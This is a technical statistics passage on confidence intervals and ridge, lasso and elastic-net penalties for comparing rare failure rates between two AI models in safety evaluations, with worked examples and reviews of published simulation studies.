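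Noma, Sunada and Gosho (2025), in *Quasi-likelihood ratio tests and the Bartlett-type correction for improved inferences*, start from a different statistic. It measures how much the sum of squared residuals grows when the difference is fixed at *d*. In a plain comparison, this is

*T* = [*nm*/(*n* + *m*)] × (*q̂* − *p̂* − *d*)²

*T* would follow the chi-squared distribution if each outcome had a variance of 1. An outcome with a 1% failure rate has a variance of about 0.01, so *T* is roughly 100 times too small. The *Bartlett-type correction* rescales it:

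1. Fit the model with the difference fixed at *d*.
2. Simulate at least 200 sets of outcomes from the fitted rates.
3. Calculate *T* for each set and take the average, *C*.
4. Keep *d* if *T*/*C* is at most 3.84.

Dividing by *C* gives the statistic an average of 1, the same as the chi-squared distribution. In a plain comparison, the tester can calculate *C* without simulation. If both fitted rates are between 0 and 1, *T*/*C* is the squared estimation error divided by its variance under *d*, which is an ordinary squared score statistic.

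### How well the repairs worked in simulations

Noma and colleagues simulated studies of 40, 60 and 80 people, with 5,000 data sets per scenario. They based the simulations on a study of employment among people with epilepsy since childhood. Each regression had four covariates, including an exposure that affected 10% or 20% of people. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for modified least-squares regression. Each range covers three strengths of association between the exposure and a confounder.

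| Event rate | Share exposed | People | Wald | Bartlett-type | Bootstrap of *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 80 | 92–93% | 95% | 95% |
| 40% | 10% | 40 | 74–75% | 96% | 96% |
| 20% | 10% | 80 | 85–86% | 96% | 95% |
| 20% | 10% | 40 | 66–67% | 97–98% | 95–96% |

In the last row, about four people have the exposure, and often none of them has the event. The Wald interval then behaves as it does in Example 2. Noma and Gosho found the same pattern with 20 to 100 people. The coverage of their bootstrap interval stayed close to 95% even with 20 people, while the version with the 3.84 cut-off sometimes had coverage that was too low with 50 or fewer.

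These results are good evidence that the bootstrap methods work for small studies of common events. AI evaluations have more outputs but far lower failure rates, often below 1%. The simulation step can go wrong when fitted rates are close to zero, and an AI evaluation's fitted rates can be closer to zero than those of a small study with the same number of events.

### When the fitted failure rate is zero

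Whether a parametric bootstrap works when A's fitted failure rate is zero depends on which end of the interval the software is computing.

When *d* is below the observed difference, the refit gives A a positive failure rate. The simulated data sets then include failures by A, so the bootstrap can represent the uncertainty about A. These values of *d* are at the lower end of the interval, which determines whether A is convincingly safer. The Bartlett-type lower limit is about 0.02 points in Example 1 and −2.5 points in Example 2.

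For values of *d* above the observed difference, the refit gives A a negative failure rate. In Example 1, testing a difference of 2 points gives fitted rates of −0.6% for A and 1.4% for B. The algorithm raises A's rate to zero before simulating, so A never fails in the simulated data. The bootstrap therefore simulates a true difference of 1.4 points instead of the 2 points being tested.

The quasi-score statistic has a further problem when A's variance is zero, because step 4 then requires inverting a singular matrix. The April 2025 version of rqlm uses a pseudo-inverse instead (in *R/qesci.ls.r*), but the result has no clear statistical meaning.

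The table shows the upper limits that follow from these rules in a plain comparison.

| Method | Upper limit, Example 1 | Upper limit, Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-score, with the pseudo-inverse | about 8 points | about 25 points |
| Bootstrap of the quasi-score statistic | about 3 points | about 7 points |
| Bartlett-type correction | about 11 points | 100 points |

None of these limits makes sense, except perhaps the 3-point limit. The difference cannot exceed B's failure rate, and the data suggest that rate is at most about 2% in either example. The Bartlett-type limit reaches 100 points in Example 2 because *C* grows along with *T*, and *T*/*C* never exceeds 1.21.

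If the software's search for a limit takes too many steps, it stops with a message about "the separation issue" and a suggestion to use the bootstrap version. The bootstrap program, *R/bsci.ls.r*, has a similar stopping rule, with an instruction to contact the authors. Extreme limits also appear in Noma and colleagues' analysis of 44 people with epilepsy, 11 of whom were not employed. For symptoms of a mood disorder, the Wald interval for the risk difference was 15 to 93 percentage points, and the Bartlett-type interval was 2.5 to 100.

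An upper limit that is too high makes the interval much less informative, although it does not lower coverage. This would be a serious problem for a tester who wants to show that a new model is at most slightly worse than the old one.

### Why a drug-safety simulation found robust variance adequate

Sato and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about robust variance in their vaccine simulations, and they recommend it for such studies. When about half the people were vaccinated, coverage was too high if the vaccine had no effect, fell to around 90% as the true difference grew, and approached 95% as it grew further. When 70% to 95% were vaccinated, coverage started too high and approached 95% as the difference grew.

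Part of the explanation is that their results leave out data sets with no events, where the Wald interval shrinks to a point. The next table estimates how much this omission matters in a study of 1,000 people, half of them vaccinated, where the risk without the vaccine is 0.1%. The estimates ignore sex, the only covariate in their regression.

| True difference | Data sets with no events | Coverage without those data sets | Coverage with them |
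|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 22% | 99% | 77% |
| 0.2 points | 14% | 90% | 77% |
| 0.5 points | 3% | 96% | 93% |

The third column follows the pattern that Sato and colleagues report, including the dip to 90%, which they could not explain. The dip seems to come from data sets in which only unvaccinated people have events. With 500 people per arm and one such event, the interval barely includes a true difference of 0.1 points and narrowly excludes 0.2. The fourth column is more relevant to AI evaluations, because a tester who finds no failures in either model still has to report something.

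The simulations also never combined equal risks with many events. When the vaccine had no effect, only one event was expected in the whole study, so four events in one arm and none in the other were very unlikely. When there were many events, the vaccine had caused nearly all of them, so the risk in the unvaccinated arm was close to zero and treating it as exactly zero did little harm. Example 2 is dangerous because A might fail as often as B, and A's arm is too small to show this. In Noma and colleagues' worst scenario, the few exposed people had a true risk of roughly 30%, so an exposed group with no events was even more misleading.

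In Sato and colleagues' real data on tuberculosis vaccination, the choice of robust variance made little difference. After adjustment for sex, the interval barely excluded zero with both HC0 (0.013 to 1.169 points) and HC3 (0.012 to 1.170 points).

### The case against normal approximations in AI evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should not use intervals based on the central limit theorem, such as the Wald interval, when they have fewer than a few hundred data points. The theorem justifies treating an average as normally distributed in large samples. On a tool-use test with 20 questions, some of these intervals had zero width and others extended beyond 0% or 100%.

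The main simulations drew each model's true accuracy uniformly from 0% to 100% and generated tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. With 100 questions and a single model, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. For comparisons between two models, coverage was far below 95% in the smallest tests. Ordinary bootstrap intervals also performed badly. They resample the observed outcomes, so if a model had no failures, none can appear in its resamples.

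The fixed accuracies in Bowyer and colleagues' additional simulations went no higher than 95%, a 5% failure rate, so this study does not test rare failures either. I think their warning applies even more strongly to rare failures, though the number to check there is the expected number of failures in each arm rather than the number of data points. With Example 2's arm sizes and equal 1% failure rates, the Wald interval covers the true difference only about 64% of the time, despite 1,100 outputs. Bowyer and colleagues decline to set a sample size above which the approximation is safe.

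They also studied *paired* comparisons, in which both models answer the same prompts. Pairing often makes a comparison more precise, but it cannot recover the missing variance. If A never fails, the difference between their outcomes on each prompt is just B's outcome, so the paired Wald interval is almost identical to the unpaired one.

For small evaluations, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which use prior distributions and so belong with the shrinkage methods. They acknowledge that some non-Bayesian intervals, such as Newcombe's, are better than the standard one. They object that Newcombe's interval is harder to implement and missing from standard libraries, although the Python library statsmodels does include it.

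### Intervals designed for two proportions

Newcombe's interval combines two *Wilson intervals*, one for each model. A Wilson interval contains every failure rate that a score test does not reject, so it calculates the variance at the tested rate instead of the observed one. For an arm with no failures, it runs from 0 to

1.96²/(*n* + 1.96²)

This is 0.76% for A in Example 1 and 3.7% in Example 2. B's Wilson intervals are 0.31% to 2.04% and 0.54% to 1.83%.

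If A's interval runs from *l*ᴀ to *u*ᴀ and B's from *l*ʙ to *u*ʙ, Newcombe's limits for B minus A are

lower: (*q̂* − *p̂*) − √[(*q̂* − *l*ʙ)² + (*u*ᴀ − *p̂*)²]

upper: (*q̂* − *p̂*) + √[(*u*ʙ − *q̂*)² + (*p̂* − *l*ᴀ)²]

The true difference would be smaller than observed if B's true failure rate were lower than observed or A's were higher, so the lower limit for the difference uses B's lower limit and A's upper limit. In Example 2, A contributes 3.7 points and B only 0.46, so the lower limit falls to −2.7 points. A contributes nothing to the upper limit because its true failure rate cannot be below the observed zero.

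The *Miettinen–Nurminen interval* applies the score test directly to the difference. For each possible difference *d*, it finds the most likely pair of failure rates between 0% and 100% that differ by *d*. It then divides the gap between the observed difference and *d* by the standard error at those rates, with a small correction for sample size, and keeps *d* if the result is between −1.96 and 1.96. Because it never fits a negative failure rate, it avoids the truncation problem in the regression-based methods.

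| Method | Example 1, points | Example 2, points |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.02 to 1.58 | 0.38 to 1.62 |
| Newcombe | −0.11 to 2.04 | −2.73 to 1.83 |
| Miettinen–Nurminen | 0.03 to 2.04 | −2.70 to 1.83 |

Example 2 is weak evidence under both alternatives. In Example 1, their limits nearest zero fall on opposite sides of it, each by about a tenth of a point or less, so a tester shouldn't make much of whether zero is inside the interval. Newcombe's interval for the tuberculosis vaccine data would be −0.08 to 1.51 points, which includes zero, unlike the published intervals.

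For two of the situations above, it is possible to calculate coverage directly.

| True failure rates and outputs | Wald | Newcombe | Miettinen–Nurminen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0%, B 0.2%, 500 outputs each | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Both 1%, A 100 outputs, B 1,000 | 64% | 96% | 96% |

The first row shows that these methods can give wider intervals than necessary when failures are very rare. Neither guarantees 95% coverage in every case.

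*Exact unconditional intervals* do offer that guarantee if the outputs are independent. To test a difference *d*, the software takes every pair of failure rates that differ by *d* and adds up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the observed one. It rejects *d* only if the total is below 5% for every pair. In Example 1, if both models failed 0.6% of the time, a score statistic as large as the observed one would occur in about 4.7% of evaluations. The maximum of this probability over all shared failure rates is close to 5%, so this method also puts Example 1 on the borderline. Exact intervals require more computation, are often too wide, and depend on how the tester defines "extreme".

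Agresti and Caffo's interval, another common choice, adds artificial failures to the data, so it is a form of shrinkage. For a plain comparison of two models, the Newcombe and Miettinen–Nurminen intervals are a better benchmark for penalised regression than the Wald interval. To improve on them, a penalised method would have to produce shorter intervals while keeping coverage near 95%.

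## How ridge, lasso and elastic-net penalties change the estimated difference

In a simple two-model comparison, short formulas give how far ridge, lasso and elastic-net penalties pull the estimated difference toward zero. A fixed ridge penalty rescales the estimate and its standard error by the same factor, so the standard error still omits the uncertainty about a model with no observed failures.

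### From least squares to a penalised fit

Penalties usually go with a likelihood, but modified least-squares regression does not maximise the true likelihood of a 0/1 outcome. Kitano and Noma therefore use a *quasi-log-likelihood*, a function whose slope is the estimating equation that the regression solves. Least squares gives every output a variance of 1, and the function is then

−½ Σ (*Y*ᵢ − μᵢ)²

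Maximising it is the same as minimising the sum of squared errors. Kitano and Noma combine it with one of three penalties. Ridge penalises the squared coefficients, lasso penalises their absolute values, and elastic net mixes the two. The parameter λ sets how strongly the penalty shrinks the coefficients, and α sets the mixture, from pure ridge at α = 0 to pure lasso at α = 1.

A fit that maximises this function has to subtract the penalty, but the paper prints a plus sign, which would reward large coefficients. A Japanese poster on the same work, *修正ポアソン回帰・修正最小二乗回帰におけるRidge回帰、Lasso回帰とElastic-net* (北野, 2024), has the same plus sign and describes minimising the sum. That makes sense only if the first term is the negative log-likelihood. The mismatch looks like a notation error. Kitano and Noma used glmnet, an R package for penalised regression, which correctly minimises the squared error plus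 the penalty.

The software first standardises each predictor, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that the penalty does not depend on the predictor's units. It leaves the intercept unpenalised, so the penalty does not pull the overall failure rate away from its observed value.

### The formulas for two arms

Let *d̂* be the observed difference, B minus A, and let π be B's share of all *N* outputs. The model indicator (0 for A, 1 for B) has standard deviation

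*s* = √[π(1 − π)]

The standard deviation of the 0/1 model indicator is 0.5 when both models have the same number of outputs, as in Example 1 (0 failures in 500 outputs against 4 in 500). It is 0.287 in Example 2 (0 failures in 100 outputs against 10 in 1,000).

If γ is the coefficient of the standardised indicator, the risk difference is γ/*s*. Half the mean squared error equals ½(γ − *s d̂*)² plus a constant. Without a penalty, this is smallest when γ = *s d̂*, so the estimated risk difference equals the observed difference, *d̂*.

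Ridge adds λγ²/2. Setting the slope to zero gives γ − *s d̂* + λγ = 0, so γ = *s d̂*/(1 + λ). Lasso adds λ|γ|, which has a constant slope of λ when γ is positive, so γ = *s d̂* − λ until it reaches zero and stops. Elastic net adds λ[α|γ| + (1 − α)γ²/2]. Dividing by *s* gives the penalised risk difference when *d̂* is positive:

ridge: *d̂*/(1 + λ)

lasso: *d̂* − λ/*s*, or 0 if that is negative

elastic net: (*d̂* − λα/*s*)/(1 + λ(1 − α)), or 0 if that is negative

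Ridge shrinks every difference by the same proportion, so it never reduces a nonzero difference to zero. Lasso subtracts the same number of percentage points from the size of every difference, which sets small differences to zero and changes large ones relatively little. The table applies both penalties to the examples.

| Penalty | Example 1, difference | Fitted rates, A and B | Example 2, difference | Fitted rates, A and B |
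|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 points | 0% and 0.8% | 1.0 points | 0% and 1.0% |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.4 points | 0.2% and 0.6% | 0.5 points | 0.45% and 0.95% |
| Lasso, λ = 0.002 | 0.4 points | 0.2% and 0.6% | 0.3 points | 0.63% and 0.94% |
| Lasso, λ = 0.004 | 0 | 0.4% and 0.4% | 0 | 0.91% and 0.91% |

A lasso estimate of exactly zero means only that the observed difference was no larger than λ/*s*, so the models may still differ in safety.

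When failures are rare, elastic net behaves almost like lasso in this comparison. With α = 0.5, the lasso part sets the difference in Example 1 to zero once λ reaches 0.008. At that λ, the ridge part alone would shrink the difference by only 0.4%.

### The same λ can mean very different amounts of shrinkage

The formulas above use half the *mean* squared error and a ridge penalty of λγ²/2. The criterion in 北野 uses the log-likelihood summed over all observations and a penalty without the factor of ½. With that scaling, ridge gives *d̂*/(1 + 2λ/*N*), so λ = 1 would hardly change the estimate in an evaluation with 1,000 outputs.

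The glmnet manual gives the same criterion as the formulas above, but adds that the package first divides the outcome by its standard deviation and converts the coefficients back afterwards, which affects ridge. In *How does glmnet perform ridge regression?*, Volker (2025) could reproduce the package's ridge coefficients by hand on simulated data only after dividing the penalty by the standard deviation of the outcome, σ. In a plain comparison the package's ridge estimate is therefore *d̂*/(1 + λ/σ).

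For a 0/1 outcome, σ depends on how common failures are. It is close to its maximum of 0.5 when half the outputs fail, but only 0.063 in Example 1, where 0.4% fail. The next table shows how this affects the 0.8-point difference.

| Scaling of the criterion | Ridge estimate in Example 1 with λ = 1 |
|---|---|
| Summed squared errors, as on the poster | 0.798 points |
| Mean squared error, outcome left alone | 0.400 points |
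| Mean squared error, outcome standardised by the package | 0.047 points |

A report that gives λ without the scaling is therefore close to useless. In glmnet, a tester who wants to halve the difference in Example 1 has to set λ to about 0.063. A value borrowed from a study of common events would also shrink too hard. With λ = 0.1, the package's ridge penalty removes 17% of a difference when the overall event rate is 41%, as in Kitano and Noma's smaller data set, and 61% in Example 1. The lasso formula does not change, because the two rescalings cancel out. (The rest of this section leaves the outcome alone.)

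The package also requires at least two predictors, so it cannot fit a model indicator on its own. A tester can add a column of constants, which gets a coefficient of zero, but using the formula is easier for a plain comparison.

### What the penalty does to a zero-failure arm

With ridge and λ = 1, model A's fitted failure rate in Example 1 rises from 0% to 0.2%, although A has not failed. This is more plausible than zero, and some readers may take it as an estimate of how often A really fails. But all of it comes from B's failures. When A has none, ridge sets A's fitted rate to

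pooled failure rate × λ/(1 + λ)

which is half the pooled rate when λ = 1. If A had produced only five outputs instead of 500, its fitted rate would be 0.4%, because the pooled rate would be higher. Ridge would still cut the difference by exactly half. A fixed λ takes no account of how much testing A has had, even though 500 harmless outputs are much better evidence of safety than five.

Ridge with a fixed λ also leaves the strength of the evidence unchanged. If *c* = 1/(1 + λ), the estimate is *c d̂* and its standard error is *c* times the unpenalized standard error, so the *z* statistic, their ratio, stays the same (about 2.0 in Example 1). The Wald interval shrinks from 0.02–1.58 points to 0.01–0.79 points. It still just excludes zero, but it now also excludes the observed difference of 0.8 points. The shorter interval is for *c* times the true difference, and multiplying the estimate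 and interval by 1 + λ recovers the original result.

A's positive fitted rate barely corrects the robust standard error, which was too small because A's residuals were all zero. In Example 2 with λ = 1, A's residuals become −0.45 percentage points each, but they contribute only 2% of the robust variance, and the *z* statistic falls only from 3.2 to 3.1.

If the tester instead calculates each output's variance as μ(1 − μ), using the penalised fitted rates rather than the residuals, *z* falls to about 1.4 in Example 2. As λ grows, *z* approaches 1.0, the value from the pooled score test. The improvement comes from the variance formula, and the score test provides it without requiring a choice of λ.

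When neither model fails, the observed difference is zero and so is the penalised one, for every λ. That is equally true after 50 outputs per model and after 50,000. (In practice the software stops with an error, because it can't standardise an outcome that never varies.)

### How much shrinkage would be best?

Shrinkage can still make the estimate more accurate. The best factor to multiply it by is *d*²/(*d*² + *V*), where *d* is the true difference and *V* is the variance of the unpenalised estimate. This factor corresponds to a ridge penalty of λ = *V*/*d*². Suppose A fails 0.1% of the time and B 0.8%, with 500 outputs from each. The true difference is 0.7 percentage points, and the standard error of the observed difference is 0.42 points.

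| Ridge λ | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 points | 0.42 points | 0.42 points |
| 0.36 (best) | 0.51 points | 0.31 points | 0.36 points |
| 1 | 0.35 points | 0.21 points | 0.41 points |
| 3 | 0.18 points | 0.11 points | 0.54 points |

The best λ lowers the typical error by only about 14%, and halving the estimated difference barely lowers it at all. In this case, the penalty reduces the error when λ is below about 1.15 and increases it above that.

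Shrinkage helps most when the evaluation provides little information about the difference. With 100 outputs per model, the best factor falls to 0.35 and the typical error drops from 0.95 points to 0.56. With 5,000 per model, the best factor is 0.96 and the typical error drops only from 0.134 points to 0.131.

Could the tester estimate the best factor from the data? The obvious approach is to put the observed difference and its estimated variance into the formula, which gives *z*²/(*z*² + 1). But when A has no failures, *z*² is close to B's number of failures, *b*, so the estimated factor is roughly

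*b*/(*b* + 1)

whatever the size of A's arm. In Example 2 this is 10/11, or 0.91, which means almost no shrinkage. With the pooled variance, *z* is about 1 and the factor would be about 0.5. The variance that the Wald interval leaves out thus also makes this way of choosing the penalty too timid, and it does so in the evaluations that need shrinkage most. Kitano and Noma choose λ by cross-validation instead, which tests how well each value predicts outcomes left out of the fit.

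### Regressions with many harm categories

The case for penalties is stronger when the regression has many coefficients, each estimated from a few failures. In the five-category version of Example 1, least squares gave A a fitted failure rate of −0.4% in each of the three categories where neither model failed. If every category has its own indicator, ridge with λ = 1 raises that rate to −0.02% and lowers A's fitted rate on cyberattacks, where A never failed, from 1.1% to 0.8%. Both fitted rates are closer to A's observed rate of zero, but the first is still negative, which is impossible for a failure rate.

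Penalties can be more useful for *model-by-category terms*, which let the difference between A and B vary by category. Without a penalty, a regression with these terms returns the observed difference in each category: 3 points on cyberattacks, 1 on weapons and 0 on the rest. A tester can instead leave the overall difference unpenalised and shrink only each category's departure from it. Halving the departures gives 1.9 points on cyberattacks, 0.9 on weapons and 0.4 on each of the others, and the overall difference remains 0.8.

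If the true failure rates are 0.1% and 0.8% in every category, the observed difference in a single category has a typical error of 0.95 points. Halving the departures reduces this error to 0.60 points, and removing them reduces it to 0.42. This is a much larger gain than any ridge penalty achieved on the overall difference in the same setting.

However, this depends on the categories being similar. If B were 3.5 points worse than A on cyberattacks and no worse on anything else, the overall difference would still be 0.7 points. Halving the departures would give an average estimate of 2.1 points on cyberattacks and 0.35 elsewhere, which would greatly understate a serious weakness and suggest a slight one in four categories where there is none. A tester with good reason to expect concentrated failures should shrink the departures less or not at all.

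glmnet does not shrink a coefficient whose penalty factor is 0. When both models answer the same prompts equally often, setting the model indicator's penalty factor to 0 gives exactly the unpenalised difference between the models. In that design, penalised regression changes the main comparison only if it shrinks the indicator's coefficient.

### Correlated covariates

Penalties also help when two covariates carry nearly the same information, such as the length of a prompt and the number of instructions in it. Least squares estimates their combined effect well but their separate effects poorly. According to the glmnet guide, ridge pulls the coefficients of correlated predictors toward each other, while lasso tends to keep one and discard the rest. With two standardised covariates and a correlation of 0.95, ridge with λ = 0.1 shrinks the sum of their coefficients by only 5% but cuts the variance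 of the gap between them to a ninth.

Correlation between a covariate and the model indicator is more dangerous, because shrinking the covariate's coefficient weakens the adjustment. In the version of Example 2 where A had the harder prompts, adjusting for category raised the estimated difference from 1.0 to 3.0 points. A ridge penalty with λ = 1 on the category coefficient alone reduces the estimate to 1.9 points. Penalising both coefficients reduces it to 0.9 points, slightly below the unadjusted estimate.

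The formula *d̂*/(1 + λ) holds only when the model indicator is uncorrelated with the covariates, as it is when both models answer the same prompts. Otherwise, some of what looks like cautious shrinkage may be poor adjustment for test difficulty. It makes little sense to heavily penalise a covariate included for adjustment.

### Rare categories get unequal treatment

Standardisation is supposed to make the penalty fair. For 0/1 predictors it does so under ridge but not under lasso. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, worked out how shrinkage depends on a binary predictor's share of ones, which they call its class balance. For predictors that are uncorrelated with each other, and ignoring noise, they found:

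- **Ridge** shrinks all binary predictors by the same proportion if the software divides each by its standard deviation. Without any scaling, it shrinks rare ones much more.
- **Lasso** treats them equally only if the software divides each by its variance. With the usual standard deviation, rare predictors lose more.
- **Elastic net** cannot treat them equally under any scaling of this kind. The tester has to weight the penalties instead, making each proportional to the predictor's variance.

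The lasso result follows from the λ/*s* in the formula above. Suppose a harm category makes up 2% of the prompts. Its indicator has a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.5 for the model indicator when the arms are equal. With λ = 0.002, lasso subtracts 0.4 points from the difference between the models and 1.4 points from the category's coefficient. If A's arm were 2% of the outputs, lasso would also subtract 1.4 points from the difference between the models.

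The penalty shrinks model-by-category terms even more, since each is the product of two binary predictors. With the same λ and equal arms, a standardised term for the 2% category loses about 2.9 points. B could be 2.8 points worse in that category than its record elsewhere would suggest, and the fitted model would show nothing unusual there. Larsson and Wallin warn against the common practice of standardising the product. They recommend centring both predictors, multiplying them, and scaling the product by the predictors' own scaling factors. In their simulations, which paired a binary predictor with a continuous one, only this approach estimated the interaction correctly.

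One of their simulations had 500 observations and 1,000 binary predictors. Twenty of the predictors had the same true effect, but their share of ones ranged from 50% to 99%. Without scaling, lasso consistently set the estimated effect of the 99% predictor to zero.

Larsson and Wallin point out that correcting the imbalance makes the estimates for rare predictors more variable. In Example 1, a category with 2% of the prompts has only 20 outputs, so one failure gives a rate of 5%. Some extra shrinkage is reasonable for a coefficient based on so little data, but the default applies it without notice to the tester, and the rare category may be the one with the most serious harms. The theory assumes normal errors with equal variance, which rare failures do not have, so the exact amounts may differ.

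### The transplant patients and the wage survey

Kitano and Noma tested the penalised methods on two existing data sets. The smaller one covers 64 people who had received blood stem cell transplants. Cytomegalovirus, a common and usually dormant virus, became active again in 26 of them (41%). The regression had 21 predictors, or about 1.2 events per predictor. The main question was whether the virus reactivated less often when the donor had five or six of a certain group of immune genes rather than one to four.

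The larger data set comes from the National Child Development Survey, which follows people born in Britain in one week of 1958. It includes 3,642 employed men, of whom 1,610 (44.2%) earned an above-average hourly wage. The regression had 18 predictors and about 89 events per predictor. The predictor most strongly associated with an above-average wage was an advanced academic qualification.

The table gives the estimates for these two predictors, with 95% intervals. For the penalised estimates, the intervals come from bootstrap resampling.

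| Method | Transplants, risk ratio | Transplants, difference in points | Wages, risk ratio | Wages, difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.38 (0.10 to 1.43) | −29 (unadjusted) | 1.81 (1.47 to 2.23) | 17 (12 to 23) |
| Ridge | 0.80 (0.25 to 1.00) | −9 (−38 to 0) | 1.67 (1.44 to 1.92) | 16 (12 to 21) |
| Lasso | 0.90 (0.13 to 1.00) | −16 (−46 to 0) | 1.63 (1.48 to 2.12) | 18 (12 to 23) |
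| Elastic net | 0.90 (0.17 to 1.00) | −15 (−44 to 0) | 1.62 (1.48 to 2.10) | 18 (12 to 23) |

The virus became active in 3 of the 16 patients whose donors had more of the genes and in 23 of the other 48, which gives the unadjusted difference of −29 percentage points.

Shrinkage was heavy in the transplant data. Kitano and Noma call the penalised estimates "adequately shrunken", but the true effect is unknown, so nobody can say whether the amount was adequate. The ridge estimate was about 31% of the unadjusted difference. As a rough guide, the formula for the best factor in a regression with no other predictors gives 31% only when the true difference is about 8 points. The 20 other predictors make the unpenalised estimate more variable and so justify more shrinkage, but if the true difference is anywhere near 29 points, ridge has removed most of it.

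The results also depend on the method and scale. Lasso shrank the risk ratio more than ridge did, but it shrank the risk difference less. For the same patients, it kept four predictors when estimating risk ratios and 11 when estimating risk differences. The elastic net's mixture also changed, from α = 0.93 (nearly pure lasso) for the ratios to 0.24 (mostly ridge) for the differences. This instability is not surprising with 26 events, but it is a reason not to read much into which predictors a model keeps.

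The penalties changed little in the wage data, as expected with so many events. Cross-validation chose a λ of 0.00046 for the lasso estimates of risk differences, and no predictor dropped out. In a plain comparison with equal arms, this λ would subtract 0.09 percentage points, which is negligible beside 17 points but would be 11% of the difference in Example 1. The lasso and elastic-net estimates for the advanced qualification are slightly larger than the unpenalised one. This may be mostly rounding, although a penalty can increase one coefficient when it shrinks others that are correlated with it.

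Kitano and Noma suggest that their methods could improve accuracy and precision, and point to the narrower intervals. Without simulations, we cannot tell whether those intervals keep their coverage. Kitano and Noma also did not test the methods on a main comparison in which one group had no failures. The separation in the transplant data came from the four diagnoses that had only one patient each. In the main comparison, both groups had infections, and the overall event rate was about 100 times the failure rate in Example 1.

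## Choosing the penalty strength and computing an interval after shrinkage

The formulas for the penalised difference do not specify the penalty strength λ. Kitano and Noma choose λ by ten-fold cross-validation and then compute a confidence interval by bootstrap resampling. Both steps depend on the observed failures and treat an arm with no failures as if its failure rate were exactly zero.

### Ten-fold cross-validation with four failures

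Ten-fold cross-validation has three steps:

1. The software splits the outputs at random into ten equal groups, called *folds*.
2. For each candidate λ, it fits the regression to nine folds and predicts the outcomes in the tenth, until it has left out every fold once.
3. It averages the squared prediction errors and keeps the λ with the smallest average.

In Example 1 (0 failures in 500 outputs against 4 in 500), at least six of the ten folds contain no failures. Knowing which model produced an output lowers the mean squared prediction error by only ¼ × 0.008², or 0.000016, which is 0.4% of the outcome's variance of about 0.004.

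For ridge, the chosen amount of shrinkage has a simple formula if every fold contains the same share of each model's outputs. Suppose A has no failures, B has *b*, and fold *k* contains *f*ₖ of them. The difference estimated without fold *k* is then proportional to *b* − *f*ₖ. If ridge multiplies every difference by *c*, the part of the cross-validation error that depends on *c* is proportional to

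*c*² Σ(*b* − *f*ₖ)² − 18*c* Σ *f*ₖ(*b* − *f*ₖ)

This is smallest at

*c* = 9(*b*² − *S*)/(8*b*² + *S*)

where *S* is the sum of the squared *f*ₖ. In Example 1, *b* is always 4, but *S* depends on which folds the four failures happen to fall into.

| Where B's four failures fall | Chance | Ridge estimate | Lasso estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different folds | 51% | 0.65 points | 0.8 points |
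| Two in one fold, the others apart | 43% | 0.54 points | 0.8 points |
| Two in each of two folds | 3% | 0.42 points | 0.8 points |
| Three in one fold, one in another | 3% | 0.31 points | 0 |
| All in one fold | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Every row uses the same data, so two testers who analyse the same outputs with different random seeds could report ridge estimates of 0.65 and 0.54 points, or occasionally 0.31. Lasso estimates vary less between seeds, but with balanced folds, cross-validation either leaves the difference unchanged or shrinks it to zero.

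The ridge estimates vary because the error curve is almost flat. In the first row, halving the difference instead of using the best factor would raise the average error by less than 0.000002, or about 0.04%. glmnet also offers a more cautious rule, which takes the largest λ whose error is within one standard error of the minimum. In Example 1, that standard error is about 0.0016, a hundred times the largest reduction in error possible from knowing which model was tested. This rule therefore removes almost all of the estimated difference.

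A tester can avoid random variation from how outputs are split into folds by leaving out one output at a time. The ridge factor is then about (*b* − 1)/*b*, where *b* is B's number of failures. This gives 0 for one failure, 0.5 for two, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten.

Neither formula contains the number of outputs from A. In Example 2 (0 in 100 against 10 in 1,000), leave-one-out cross-validation keeps 90% of the difference, and it would still keep 90% if A had produced 10,000 harmless outputs. Plugging the pooled variance into the formula for the best factor gave about 0.5. Cross-validation repeats the error of the Wald interval because, when A never fails, a predicted failure rate of zero fits A's outputs perfectly, however few there are.

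### Good predictions and bad coefficients

*Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* (Šinkovec, Geroldinger and colleagues, 2020) studies the same conflict between prediction and estimation in logistic regression. Under complete separation, an unpenalised logistic model predicts every outcome correctly, so its cross-validated error is zero. The best λ for prediction is then zero, which leaves the coefficients infinite.

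A zero-failure arm causes *quasi-complete* separation, a milder form in which the model predicts only some outcomes perfectly. The best λ then depends on how the software measures prediction error. Many programs use the *deviance*, which is minus twice the log-likelihood and heavily penalises confident mistakes. Shrinkage raises the predicted risk in the event-free group above zero, which increases the deviance there. It may reduce the deviance in other groups, but often not by enough to offset the increase, so the best λ can still be zero. With squared prediction error, the best λ is zero only under complete separation. Šinkovec and colleagues proved this for models in which every combination of categories has its own coefficient, and it may not hold for others.

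A positive λ can still be far too small. In one example, all seven women who used a diaphragm had a urinary tract infection. Tuning by deviance always chose the smallest λ available, however small. Tuning by squared error chose a larger one, but the model still gave diaphragm users a 99.95% probability of infection. Firth's correction gave 94%, which is more believable after seven cases.

Their alternative, *B-tuning*, chooses λ to minimise the estimated mean squared error of the coefficients instead of the prediction error. This error depends on the true coefficients, so the method substitutes Firth's estimates, which are finite even under separation. They proved that the chosen λ is then always above zero. The procedure draws bootstrap samples, finds the best λ in each and uses the average of these values. For the interval, it computes a penalised likelihood curve on the original data for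 each value and pools the curves, so the interval reflects the uncertainty about λ.

They compared the methods in 27 simulated settings with 1,000 data sets each. The settings combined 80, 200 or 500 people with 7, 10 or 15 covariates and three strengths of the main effect. About 10% of people had the event. The share of data sets with separation ranged from 0.2% to 82.2%. They analysed each setting with and without five irrelevant covariates. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals for the covariate that usually caused the separation.

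| Method | Lowest coverage | Highest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, tuned by cross-validated deviance | 26.6% | 98.4% |
| Ridge, tuned by Akaike's information criterion | 19% | 98.3% |
| Ridge, B-tuned | 89.7% | 98.7% |

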